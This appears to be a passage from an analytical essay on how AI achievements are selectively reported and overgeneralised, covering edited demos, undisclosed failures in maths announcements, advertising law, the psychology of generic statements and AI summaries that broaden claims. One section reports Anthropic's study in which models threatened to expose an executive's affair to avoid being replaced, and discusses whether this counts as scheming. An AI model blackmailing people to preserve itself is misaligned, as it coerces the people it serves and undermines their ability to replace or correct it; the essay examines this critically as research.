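Companies also select what viewers see within a single demonstration. In December 2023, Google launched its Gemini models with a video called "Hands-on with Gemini". A person drew pictures, moved objects and made hand gestures, and a voice seemed to respond live. Google disclosed in the video's YouTube description that it had reduced the delays and shortened the answers. After the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked about the video, Google confirmed that it had made it by giving the model still images and written prompts.

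In Google's Gemini video, a person silently makes the gestures for rock, paper and scissors, and a voice names the game. In the version on Google's developer blog, the model received images of the three gestures together, with a question and the hint "it's a game". Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, replied to the criticism that all the prompts and outputs were real, though shortened, and that the video illustrated what products built with Gemini could look like. The model recognised the game from three pictures and a hint. Viewers had reason to think it could also follow live video and speech without a hint, but the demonstration was not evidence for that.

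The start-up Cognition introduced Devin in March 2024 as "the first AI software engineer". One of its videos showed Devin doing a paid job from the freelance marketplace Upwork. The programmer Carl Brown compared the video with the job posting and criticised it on YouTube the next month. The client had asked for instructions for running a computer-vision model on a cloud server, but Devin had done something else. Brown also found that some of the errors Devin fixed were in code it had written itself.

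Cognition's technical report on Devin did give a success rate. Devin solved 79 of 570 tasks (13.86%) chosen at random from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. This was far above the previous best result, but most people would expect a software engineer to solve more than one problem in seven. In January 2025, researchers at Answer.AI reported that in a month of their own tests, Devin succeeded at 3 of 20 tasks, failed at 14 and gave unclear results on 3. Coding systems have improved greatly since then, so these figures are now only of historical interest, but they show how little viewers could infer about Devin's success rate from one filmed job.

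### The decision to announce

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented what the company called "a selection of ten results". An internal version of Astra, OpenAI's next major model, had produced them. OpenAI put the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000, but did not say how many problems the model had tried.

Senén Barro, a computer scientist at the University of Santiago de Compostela, accepted that the ten solutions were correct but objected that OpenAI had not reported its failures. In Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems*, he compared the announcement to a lottery winner who reports winning 20,000 euros with a 20-euro ticket. If the winner had bought 5,000 euros' worth of tickets, the profit would be 15,000 euros, not 19,980. Barro added that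 the hidden failures change what a proof cost to obtain but don't reduce its value.

In FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra's two successful attempts in the benchmark run cost $465 together, while the whole run cost roughly $20,000. A company that quoted only the $465 would have understated the cost of getting those successes by a factor of about 40.

The missing failures are one of several gaps. *Mathematics in the age of AI* complains of "severe reporting bias", the tendency for successes to be published and failures not, and of commercial and other non-scientific incentives. Adamczewski and Bloom take four shortcomings from Tao's essay and add a fifth:

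- **Failures.** Companies often don't list the problems they tried, which leaves "a numerator without a denominator".
- **Costs.** Companies often leave out how many attempts they made and how much computing they used.
- **Human guidance.** The users are often skilled mathematicians, whose prompts may have steered the model towards the solution.
- **Overlap with existing literature.** The model may have reproduced a solution from its training data, or combined known results and techniques. The second can be legitimate research, and experts may need time to judge which of the two happened.
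- **Comparison across models.** If only one model tried the problem, nobody knows whether others could have solved it, or when models first became able to.

OpenAI filled some of these gaps two months later. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which accompanied the October release, promised statistics on the number of problems attempted, estimates of computing use and ten summaries of the model's reasoning. The table compares what the company disclosed about the two sets of results.

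| | Ten results (August 2026) | 372 results (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | not given | about 4,000 |
| Cost | about $2,000 for finding the solutions | average equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| Human guidance | people helped write up the proofs; prompts not published | prompts published for ten results |
| Overlap with literature | no progress on the main results for at least a decade, according to OpenAI | better citations promised for future releases |
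| Comparison across models | none in the announcement | none in the announcement |

The October figures were enough to calculate a rate, but not the cost of any particular result. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that three hours of ChatGPT Pro costs between $100 and $1,000. The most celebrated result showed that the zeta function has no zeros in part of the region where they might have been. It did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more computing. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had spent millions of dollars on computing for an earlier result, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids. Applying the October average to either result would badly underestimate its cost.

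The number of successes can also change after an announcement. Within days of the October release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others. Leech and colleagues consider this normal for research at this level. At that point, 42% of the results came with complete computer-checkable proofs.

### What spreads

Tao pointed out in January that people who try an AI tool on an open problem and get nowhere have little reason to report it. Failures that are reported are also less likely to go viral than successes. Even if everyone published every result, and a database listed a thousand failures and ten successes, people would mostly share the successes.

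In October 2025, a claim also became stronger as it spread. The mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke had used GPT-5 to search for solutions to Erdős problems. Sellke reported that the search had found answers to ten problems "listed as open" and substantial partial results on another eleven. OpenAI's vice-president for science, Kevin Weil, changed the crucial words when he passed on the news. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, he announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", and added that all of them had been open for decades. The Decoder reported that other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.

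GPT-5 had found published papers that already contained the solutions. Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that his website lists a problem as open when he personally does not know of a paper that solves it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Weil's post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had helped spread it apologised, as Nusca reported in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025).

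Sellke's sentence was an accurate existential claim about finding solutions in the literature. Weil used nearly the same words about a different task, producing solutions that nobody had found before, and the ten cases were no evidence that the model could do that. The literature search was still useful, and Bloom called the model's ability to do it impressive. OpenAI later classified the work correctly in a November 2025 paper by Bubeck and colleagues, which puts this part of the Erdős work in a chapter on "deep literature search" and a second part, also by Sawhney and Sellke, in a chapter on new results.

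Scientific American later reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the solved column since October 2025. Most of the help was again literature search, but in at least two cases a model had produced an original proof with little human input. Those proofs support the claim that AI can solve open Erdős problems, and they may have made it easy to forget the correction that the ten solutions from October 2025 were not new.

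Numbers can also change in retelling. OpenAI's August announcement gave $2,000 as the total token cost of finding solutions to "these problems", which reads most naturally as the cost for all ten. The programmer Simon Willison's summary gave it as the cost of each one, a tenfold difference. But Willison (2026) also remarked that there was no news of how many problems OpenAI had spent $2,000 on without reaching a solution.

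Reporters can counteract this selection by reporting the success rate alongside the success. In January 2026, after GPT-5.2 Pro helped solve another Erdős problem, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* added in its headline that most attempts still failed, and gave a success rate of 1% to 2% in the text.

### Disclosure rules in mathematics

Mathematicians have started to ask for the missing information. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* of June 2026 criticises companies for announcing results in press releases and blog posts without disclosing what other scientists need to evaluate them. It asks authors to add a section to their papers on the tools and computing resources they used, and asks companies that work with mathematicians to meet at least the same standards. This would partly address the cost problem. But the declaration is voluntary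 and does not specifically ask authors to report failed attempts.

An independent advisory group of mathematicians published a second set of recommendations, aimed at AI laboratories, on 29 September, after more than 600 people had answered its survey. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) went further than disclosure and asked companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that outsiders cannot use. OpenAI said it drew on the recommendations for its October release a week later, but it rejected this request, arguing that it needs to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics and other sciences to develop tools for those fields.

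The disagreement affects the denominator, because outsiders can't check it. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) attributes the figure of about 4,000 problems to OpenAI and gives no other source for it. Researchers can check a published proof without trusting the company that produced it, but to check a count of failures they need either the records of the attempts or access to the model so they can repeat the attempts.

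A rule that dealt with all the filters would have to apply before the first attempt. A company would publish its list of problems and benchmarks, the number of attempts and the budget, and afterwards report the results for every problem and benchmark. If it publishes the list only after the attempts, readers have to trust that it has left nothing out. Commercial secrecy makes companies reluctant to accept such a rule, and some research does not fit it, since mathematicians often change the problem as they learn more. In those cases, a company could at least record the changes and include abandoned problems in its count.

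### Advertising rules on typical results

Consumer law has dealt with a similar problem for decades. An advertisement for a diet may show a customer who really lost 30 kilograms, while most customers lose two. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, covers such cases in its Endorsement Guides. If an advertisement describes one customer's experience with a key feature of a product, the FTC expects people to take it as what consumers will generally achieve. The advertiser therefore needs evidence that the experience is representative. Without it, the advertisement should clearly disclose the results people can generally expect in the circumstances shown, and the advertiser needs evidence for those results too.

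Until 2009, advertisers could usually protect themselves with a line such as "results not typical". The FTC withdrew this protection after its research suggested that many people still expected results like those advertised. For AI products, a similar disclaimer might be "outputs may vary". Customers can infer from it that failures occur, but not how often.

The guides apply to endorsements, meaning messages that people are likely to take as the views or experiences of someone other than the advertiser. If a software company's advertisement quotes a customer whose AI agent finished a week's work in an hour, the company needs to know what results customers generally get. An engineer's claim about the company's own model is not normally an endorsement. The guides also don't cover a user with no connection to the company who posts a lucky success, or a journalist who reports one. The guides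 are the FTC's interpretation of the general ban on deception, not a binding rule, so the agency has to prove that a particular advertisement violated that ban.

That general ban also covers claims companies make in their own name, including staged demonstrations. In 1965, the US Supreme Court upheld an FTC order against Colgate-Palmolive over a television commercial in which a razor seemed to shave sandpaper coated with shaving cream. The "sandpaper" was plexiglass covered with sand. The Court held that it was deceptive to let viewers think they were seeing a real test, even if the cream could do what the commercial claimed.

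In 2025, the FTC applied the requirement for evidence to an AI product's accuracy rate. Workado, an American company, advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, independent tests found it only 53% accurate on general-purpose text, little better than chance. The FTC alleged that the tool's model had been trained or fine-tuned to work well only on academic writing, although Workado marketed it for a much wider range of text. Under the settlement, which the FTC made final in August 2025, Workado may not advertise the tool's effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence. It also had to notify customers and send the FTC compliance reports. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

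Workado had published a rate, which customers and testers could compare with results on ordinary text. A company that announces only its successes gives the FTC no rate to check. OpenAI's ten August results were correct, came from a model that was not yet for sale, and did not rely on any customer's experience. The Endorsement Guides therefore probably did not require OpenAI to disclose how many problems the model had failed to solve.

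## How readers and reporters generalise from an example

Even if a company disclosed every failure, readers would still have to judge how widely a reported success applies. They often generalise too far, even from accurate reports. One cause is that the most natural way to state a finding in English leaves out how many cases it covers. Readers also expect a machine with one ability to have the others that usually accompany it in people, and each retelling can broaden the claim further.

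### Sentences without a quantifier

"AI solves maths problems" contains no "some", "most" or "all". Linguists call such a sentence a generic because it generalises about a category without saying how many cases it covers. No fixed percentage makes a generic true. *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* (Cella, Marchak and colleagues, 2022) gives standard examples. "Ducks lay eggs" sounds true and "Ducks are female" sounds false, although more ducks are female than lay eggs. "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" sounds true although fewer than 1% of mosquitoes carry it. An exception refutes a universal claim but not a generic, so a writer can defend "AI solves maths problems" by citing very few solved problems.

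In 2010 the psychologists Andrei Cimpian, Amanda Brandone and Susan Gelman tested how people use such sentences. They invented the animals so that nobody could rely on knowledge of real ones. One group read a generic such as "Lorches have purple feathers" and estimated what percentage of lorches had them. Another group read that 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the animals had a feature, as in "30% of lorches have purple feathers", and judged whether the generic was true.

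The first group's estimates averaged about 95%. For the second group, the researchers averaged the percentages at which people had answered "true". Cella and colleagues report this average as about 70%, and Brandone, Gelman and Hedglen (2015), in *Children's Developing Intuitions About the Truth Conditions and Implications of Novel Generics*, as about 65%. By either figure, people accepted the sentence at a lower percentage than they took it to imply.

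Cella and colleagues found the same gap with 112 adults, and then with 213 more who read about either invented animals or invented groups of people. The table gives their results for generics about the animals' physical features.

| Share of the animals with the feature | Share of answers that the generic was true |
|---|---|
| 10% | 20.5% |
| 30% | 31.3% |
| 50% | 68.8% |
| 70% | 85.7% |
| 90% | 84.8% |
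| 100% | 98.2% |

In this research, people accepted generics that fit only 10% of cases in about one answer in five. The finding is often summarised as "we accept generics even when only 10% of cases fit", an existential claim that readers can easily take for a general one. Still, a single journalist who accepts such a generic is enough to mislead readers. If a system solves 10% of the problems in some class, the journalist can write "AI solves these problems" without stating a false number, and readers may conclude that the system solves close to 95% of them.

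#### A dispute about the measurement

The figure of 70% depends on the researchers' scoring method, which averages the percentages at which a person answers "true". Someone who accepts the generic whenever at least half the animals have the feature answers "true" at 50%, 70% and 90%, and scores (50 + 70 + 90) / 3 = 70%, well above their real minimum of 50%. Someone who takes "most" to mean "more than half" scores (70 + 90) / 2 = 80% on sentences with "most", although 51% would satisfy them.

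Reuter, Neufeld and Del Pinal argue in *Asymmetry Effects in Generic and Quantified Generalizations* that this method hid a gap for "most". In the 2010 experiments, people accepted "most" sentences at about 80% and also took them to mean about 80%, so many researchers concluded that only generics mislead in this way. Reuter and colleagues instead asked people for the minimum percentage that would make a sentence true. Sentences with "most", "some", "usually" and "typically" then also showed a gap of around 10 percentage points. The gap for generics was statistically significant when they described dangerous features, but not when they described plain features such as red feathers.

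The two groups disagree about how little evidence people need before they accept a generic, but they agree that listeners take it to cover a large share of cases. In Reuter and colleagues' experiments, listeners gave higher percentages for generics than for "most". A reporter who changes "AI solves these problems" to "AI solves most of these problems" therefore narrows the claim, but probably not enough to match the evidence. "AI solved 6 of these 10 problems" leaves the reader much less to guess.

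People don't always look for counterexamples, even when a claim includes the word "all". *Do Ducks Lay Eggs?* (Khemlani, Leslie and colleagues, 2007) found that people judged "all ducks lay eggs" true, though less often than the generic "ducks lay eggs". Most of them presumably knew that male ducks don't lay eggs.

None of these experiments was about AI, which readers already know something about and which includes very different systems. That variety may not make readers more cautious. Cella and colleagues found equally large gaps for generics about human groups and animal species, even though a separate test showed that people expected more variation within the human groups.

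### What people expect after seeing one answer

People can also generalise too far from using a model themselves. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied this with an online survey. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments, on questions from 79 tasks in mathematics, law, logic and other subjects.

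For most pairs of questions chosen at random, seeing one answer did not change people's expectations about the other. For example, a correct answer about a television comedy did not change what they expected on arithmetic. To find more pairs that did change expectations, Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small, older language model, to predict people's reactions. For random pairs, it predicted a 46% chance that someone would revise their expectations after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. A failure on an easy question lowered expectations for harder ones, but a success changed little.

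The researchers then compared these predicted expectations with the real answers of eight language models. Their score for each question was

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the person's expected probability of a correct answer. The number α sets how much a wrong answer matters. A person who relies on a model only when at least 50% sure of it has α = 1, and one who needs to be 99% sure has α = 99. Vafa and colleagues rescaled the average score to lie between 0 and 1.

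GPT-4, the strongest of the eight models, scored highest at the 50% threshold (0.569) but lowest at the 99% threshold (0.379). The researchers concluded that when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can do worse on the questions people choose to give it, because people become overconfident about it. The reversal was small, since all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 at the 99% threshold. The study also used BERT to predict people's expectations, rather than measuring them directly in people who had used these eight models.

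Vafa and colleagues illustrate this mechanism with two hypothetical models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user learns to give the first model only arithmetic, and gets no wrong answers. The same user sees the second model do multivariable calculus, assumes it can do all three kinds of mathematics, and gives it equal numbers of questions of each kind. A third of its answers are wrong, although it can do everything the first model can and more.

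The assumption would be reasonable about a person, since almost everyone who can do multivariable calculus learned single-variable calculus first. Melanie Mitchell makes a similar point about exams written for people in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. Such an exam may be a good guide to a person's wider abilities, but a machine may pass it in a different way.

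Vafa and colleagues found real cases of the same mistake. Llama 2 correctly answered a question about David Hume's theory of morality. People who saw such an answer became more confident that a model could tell which of two short stories described a clear moral wrong, but Llama 2 failed at that.

All eight models are now obsolete, and the researchers expected that people's habits might change as they learned more about AI. GPT-4's ranking is therefore of historical interest. But users of newer models can make the same mistake wherever a model is weak and a human expert would not be.

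### From the paper to the AI summary

Most people learn about a result from someone else's account of it. The four sentences below describe GPT-6 Astra's result in October's First Proof test. The first is accurate, and the other three are invented to show how a claim can widen in stages.

| Stage | Sentence | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Results | GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten research problems in October 2026, with one attempt at each. | nothing yet |
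| Press release | GPT-6 Astra solves most research problems in a test by mathematicians. | the number of problems, the date and the attempts |
| Headline | AI solves research problems in mathematics | the system, the test and "most" |
| AI summary | AI can now do the work of research mathematicians. | the restriction to solving problems that someone else has posed |

Each sentence is close to the one before it, so an editor who compares only neighbouring sentences may not object to any of the changes, even though the last sentence is a different claim from the first.

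Researchers have measured the early stages of this process most carefully in health news. In a 2014 BMJ study, Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the underlying papers and the resulting news stories. Among releases on animal research and similar work, 36% drew stronger conclusions about humans than the papers did. So did 86% of the news stories based on those releases, compared with 10% of the stories based on the other releases. The comparison can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, but much of it was already in the releases. In AI, one company often builds the system, runs the test and writes the announcement, so no outside author checks the announcement against the results before journalists see it.

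Benchmark names make it easier to generalise from a single result. In *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*, Ananya quotes Mitchell's warning that beating people on a benchmark named after a general ability is different from beating them at that ability. If a model outscores people on a test called "reading comprehension", a headline writer can use little more than the test's name to report that the model understands text better than people do.

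Mitchell also quotes a group of AI scholars on how a high score on Olympiad problems might lead people to conclude that a system could reason about mathematics at the level of a human expert. Their example is now dated, because AI systems have since proved theorems that experts had tried and failed to prove. People who drew the broad conclusion were right about where AI was heading, but a contest score alone was not enough evidence for it.

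#### How AI summaries change a study's claims

Many readers now meet research through a chatbot's summary. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. They looked for three kinds of broadening:

- a claim about a stated group or number becomes a generic
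- a past-tense result becomes a present-tense one
- a description becomes a recommendation

The first was the most common. In one example, the original study found that two specific weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes who were on certain other treatments or none. A summary by the model LLaMA 3.3 left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the placebo, and called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease.

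Of 100 medical abstracts, 20% contained at least one broad conclusion of these kinds. When simply asked for a summary, LLaMA 3.3 included such a conclusion in 89% of its summaries, ChatGPT-4o in 65%, DeepSeek in 46% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 31%. None of the Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts. Telling a model to avoid inaccuracies usually raised the share, in ChatGPT-4o's case from 65% to 80%.

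Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts wrote for NEJM Journal Watch, a service for doctors. The expert summaries were about as cautious as the articles. The odds that an AI summary contained a broad conclusion were 4.85 times the odds for an expert one. This comparison used only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. The human writers were specialists writing for other specialists, and a university press office might have done no better than the models.

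The paper's abstract overstates the result by presenting 4.85, a ratio of odds, as "nearly five times more likely". The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and when an event is common, a ratio of odds is much larger than a ratio of probabilities. Peters and Chin-Yee likewise describe LLaMA 3.3's summaries as 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain broad conclusions. By their own counts, 20% of the abstracts and 89% of the summaries contained them, so the share was about four and a half times as high in the summaries.

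All ten models date from early 2025 or before. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, studied how people and newer models interpret broad wording. They showed 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, and collected 100 responses from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each conclusion appeared as a generic ("statins reduce..."), in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might". Participants rated how widely it applied on a five-point scale, from only the people studied to all people.

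The generic versions scored 0.36 points higher than the past-tense ones and 0.30 higher than the hedged ones. Laypeople took generics to apply more widely than most of the scientists did, and the two language models rated them higher still. A scientist may therefore write a generic with a narrow meaning in mind and not notice that the public reads it more broadly. The researchers measured ratings, so they didn't show how often the newer models broaden claims when writing summaries.

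Past-tense conclusions also seemed slightly more credible to readers than generic ones, though readers were a little less inclined to follow them up. So a reporter who writes "the system solved seven problems" makes a narrower claim than "the system solves such problems", and probably one that is at least as believable.

### Alarming examples

Readers can overgeneralise from a report of harmful behaviour in the same way. In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several companies in invented corporate scenarios. In the best-known scenario, a model reads company emails showing that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Anthropic said that it had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, and that it knew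 of no such behaviour in real use.

The 96% is a rate over repeated runs of one scenario. It supports the existential claim that these models usually choose blackmail in at least one situation. It doesn't show how many situations are like that, and the share of ordinary office tasks that lead to blackmail could be close to zero. TechCrunch's headline was "Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail". The article reported that Anthropic thought such behaviour unlikely at present, but the headline doesn't mention the scenario, so someone who read only the headline could easily take "will" to mean a general tendency.

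People may be more willing to accept such a generalisation if it describes a danger. In the 2010 experiments, people judged generics true more readily when the feature was dangerous than when it was neutral. Later results are less clear. When 10% of an invented species had a feature, Cella and colleagues' participants accepted the generic in 21% of cases if the feature was dangerous and in 16% if it was neutral. For invented groups of people, they accepted it more often if the feature was neutral. Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024), in *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, found an effect of danger but concluded that earlier work may have overestimated it.

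Listeners also seem to take a generic statement to cover slightly less of a group when it describes something dangerous. In Cella and colleagues' tests, they took a dangerous feature to apply to about 85% of a group and a neutral one to about 92%. One explanation is that people understand "Ticks carry Lyme disease" as a statement about what ticks are liable to do under the right conditions. Read that way, "AI models blackmail people" would be close to the truth. It would be far from the truth if readers took it to mean that 85% of models blackmail people, or that blackmail occurs in 85% of conversations.

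#### The chimpanzee comparison

*Lessons from a Chimp*, a July 2025 paper by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, criticises the field of research on AI scheming, which it defines as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. The paper compares this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Summerfield and colleagues argue that the ape researchers attributed human traits to the animals too freely, relied too much on anecdotes and description, and lacked a strong theory. They urge researchers on scheming to avoid the same mistakes.

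In a famous anecdote from ape language research, a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird". Some observers thought she had invented a compound word, but she may have named the water and then the bird, and a single observation can't settle which.

A defender of the scenario studies can reply that one case is enough for some purposes. If a company claims that its model will never blackmail anyone, a single run in which it does so refutes the claim, however contrived the scenario. Rare behaviour can also matter at scale, since a model that does something harmful once in 10,000 tasks will do it about 100 times in a million. On this view, engineers can use a striking example to learn what to look for and measure rates later.

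The reply is sound, but it answers only part of the criticism. Summerfield and colleagues' complaint about anecdotes is strongest against claims about how models tend to behave, which one example can't support. Their complaint about human traits also applies to existential claims, because an example proves such a claim only if it has the property in question. A transcript is enough to show that a model wrote a blackmail message, but to show that the model was scheming, researchers also have to rule out other explanations, such as that it was continuing a story whose details all pointed towards blackmail.

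Mitchell describes an earlier case in which people misdescribed a real example. Clever Hans, a horse in Germany, answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. An official investigation in 1904 found his abilities genuine, and many experts took this one horse as proof that animals can think as people do. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, or when the horse couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been reading people's expressions to know when to stop tapping. He wasn't doing arithmetic, so his correct answers didn't refute "no horse can do arithmetic", as they had seemed to.

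In a variant of the scenario that bears on the story explanation, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real or a test. The model chose blackmail in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested. This counts against the idea that the model was only playing along with an obvious test. The evidence is weaker than Pfungst's because he controlled what the horse could see, while Anthropic only sorted the runs by what the model wrote.

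## When one success is good evidence of a wider ability

Generalising from a few examples is often reasonable. A driving examiner watches a learner for less than an hour on a handful of roads, and the licence then covers every road in the country. This works because people who can handle the tested roads can nearly always handle the others. One success by an AI system is strong evidence of many more if AI abilities go together in the same way, but otherwise it shows little beyond the tested task.

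### The same success under two beliefs

Suppose an evaluator draws one task at random from a large class, and a new system solves it on its only attempt. How likely is the system to solve another task drawn the same way?

On the package belief, abilities come together. In a simple version, the system is either strong and solves 95% of the class, or weak and solves 5%, and the two are equally likely before the test. The chance of success on the first task is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5. Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of a hypothesis on new evidence, then gives

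P(strong | success) = (0.5 × 0.95) / 0.5 = 0.95

and the chance of success on the next task rises to 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905.

Under the scattered belief, the system has a 50% chance of succeeding at each task, regardless of how it does on the others. The first success is as likely as under the package belief, but the chance of success on the next task stays at 50%. The table also includes a reader who thinks every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

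| Belief | Before the test | After one success | After one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package | 50% | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| Any success rate equally likely | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| Scattered | 50% | 50% | 50% |

All three rows follow from one formula. If m is the chance of success before the test, and ρ is the correlation between success on one random task and success on another, then

P(next success | first success) = m + ρ(1 − m)

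A success therefore moves the reader a fraction ρ of the way from their starting point to certainty. In the table, ρ is 0.81 for the package belief, 1/3 for the reader with no idea, and 0 for the scattered belief.

A surprising success changes people's estimates more than an expected one. A sceptic who accepts the package belief but gives the system only a 10% chance of being strong starts with a 14% estimate that it will succeed on a given task. After one success, the estimate for another task rises to 66%.

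The success can't show which belief is right, because it had a 50% chance under both. Someone who thinks the two beliefs are equally likely should now give the system about a 70% chance of succeeding on the next task. If it fails that task, the probability of the package belief drops from 50% to about 16%, because a failure after a success is very unlikely under that belief.

The calculation also depends on the task being drawn at random. If a company reported only that the system had solved at least one of 100 random tasks, the chance of success on the next task would stay at about 50%, even for someone who holds the package belief.

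### Why exams work for people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and attributed this to a general ability. Godfrey Thomson replied that the same correlations could arise without one if each test drew on many small abilities, some of them shared between tests. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, trace the debate about general intelligence back to this controversy and find little agreement since. An examiner doesn't need to settle it, because under either explanation a pupil who does well on one test is more likely to do well on others.

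Exams also work because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, when the middle line should have seven. All of that person's haikus will be wrong in the same way, so a teacher needs only a question or two to find the mistake.

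They define an interpretation f of a concept as a rule that marks each relevant text as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f*, and F is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S for which

if f is in F, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

No person who misunderstands the concept can answer every keystone question correctly. A good exam consists of such questions, so a few correct answers can support a conclusion about how that person would answer thousands of others.

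The argument works only if the test-taker's interpretation belongs to F, the set of interpretations a person might have. A language model's interpretation may fall outside F, in which case the model can answer every keystone question correctly and still get other cases wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

### Correlations among models' abilities

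Researchers have looked for a general ability in models by using factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many scores by a few underlying quantities. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), an early study of 29 models, found three factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Later studies have mostly found one dominant factor. In *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024), a single component accounted for 75% of the variation in scores across eight Danish-language tasks, and similar analyses of Scandinavian and English benchmarks gave similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) also found a general factor, across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

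These results favour the package belief over the view that models' abilities are randomly scattered. But readers can't put the correlations straight into the formula above, because a benchmark score averages hundreds of answers, which cancels out much of the luck. Success on a single task is noisier, so ρ for two single tasks is lower than the correlation between two benchmarks.

The cause of the correlation also matters. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in benchmark scores is largely a stand-in for model size. Similarly, reading scores and running speeds correlate strongly among children between five and fifteen, because older children are better at both. The correlation is much weaker among ten-year-olds alone.

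To someone who knows nothing about a system, one success suggests that it is large and modern, and so probably good at other things. A reader who already knows that it is a leading company's newest model has taken most of that into account, so the success should change their estimate less. Kearns built a statistical model that separates size from capabilities. It fit scores from a public leaderboard better than ordinary factor analysis did, and it predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than a method based on size trends. Capabilities therefore seem to have some structure that size doesn't explain, though less than the single large factor suggests.

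#### Strong correlations and shared weaknesses

A correlation between scores on two tasks shows whether models that do better on one also tend to do better on the other. It can be perfect even if every model does badly on one of the tasks. Suppose three models answer 70%, 80% and 90% of questions about a text correctly, but only 5%, 10% and 15% of questions about a diagram. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 1, yet even the best model gets 85% of the diagram questions wrong.

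Haznitrama and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. They adapted three psychological tests for ten models, most of them from 2025. In one test, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and must avoid boxes already ruled out. Eleven people did well on the picture version, and nearly perfectly when they could see a record of their earlier moves, so memory was their main difficulty. The models always had the full record, yet several scored close to zero on the harder picture version. When the researchers added a text description to the picture, GPT-5's score in one comparison rose from 0.631 to 0.989, although the text added no information about the game.

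A person who plays this game perfectly from a text description can almost certainly play it from a picture, so examiners rarely test both. For these models, success in one format was weak evidence of success in the other. Newer models may no longer have this gap, but users can't identify the remaining gaps from a general factor.

Success on a hard task is good evidence about easier tasks if a system's success rate falls steadily as tasks get harder, as it usually does for people. A system without this pattern may prove a theorem and then miscount the items in a list. Dhar and colleagues plot a system's average success against task difficulty, which makes the pattern visible. An overall average doesn't show it, because a system that fails only the hardest tasks can have the same average as one that fails only trivial ones.

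Studies reporting that abilities barely transfer sometimes rest on weak evidence. *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise* (Alsagheer, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared six models from 2023 and 2024 on 1,000 bar-exam questions and 240 items from classic reasoning puzzles, and reported limited transfer between the two. With only six models, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant by the usual test, so the study could easily have missed a fairly strong link.

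### Correct definitions and wrong examples

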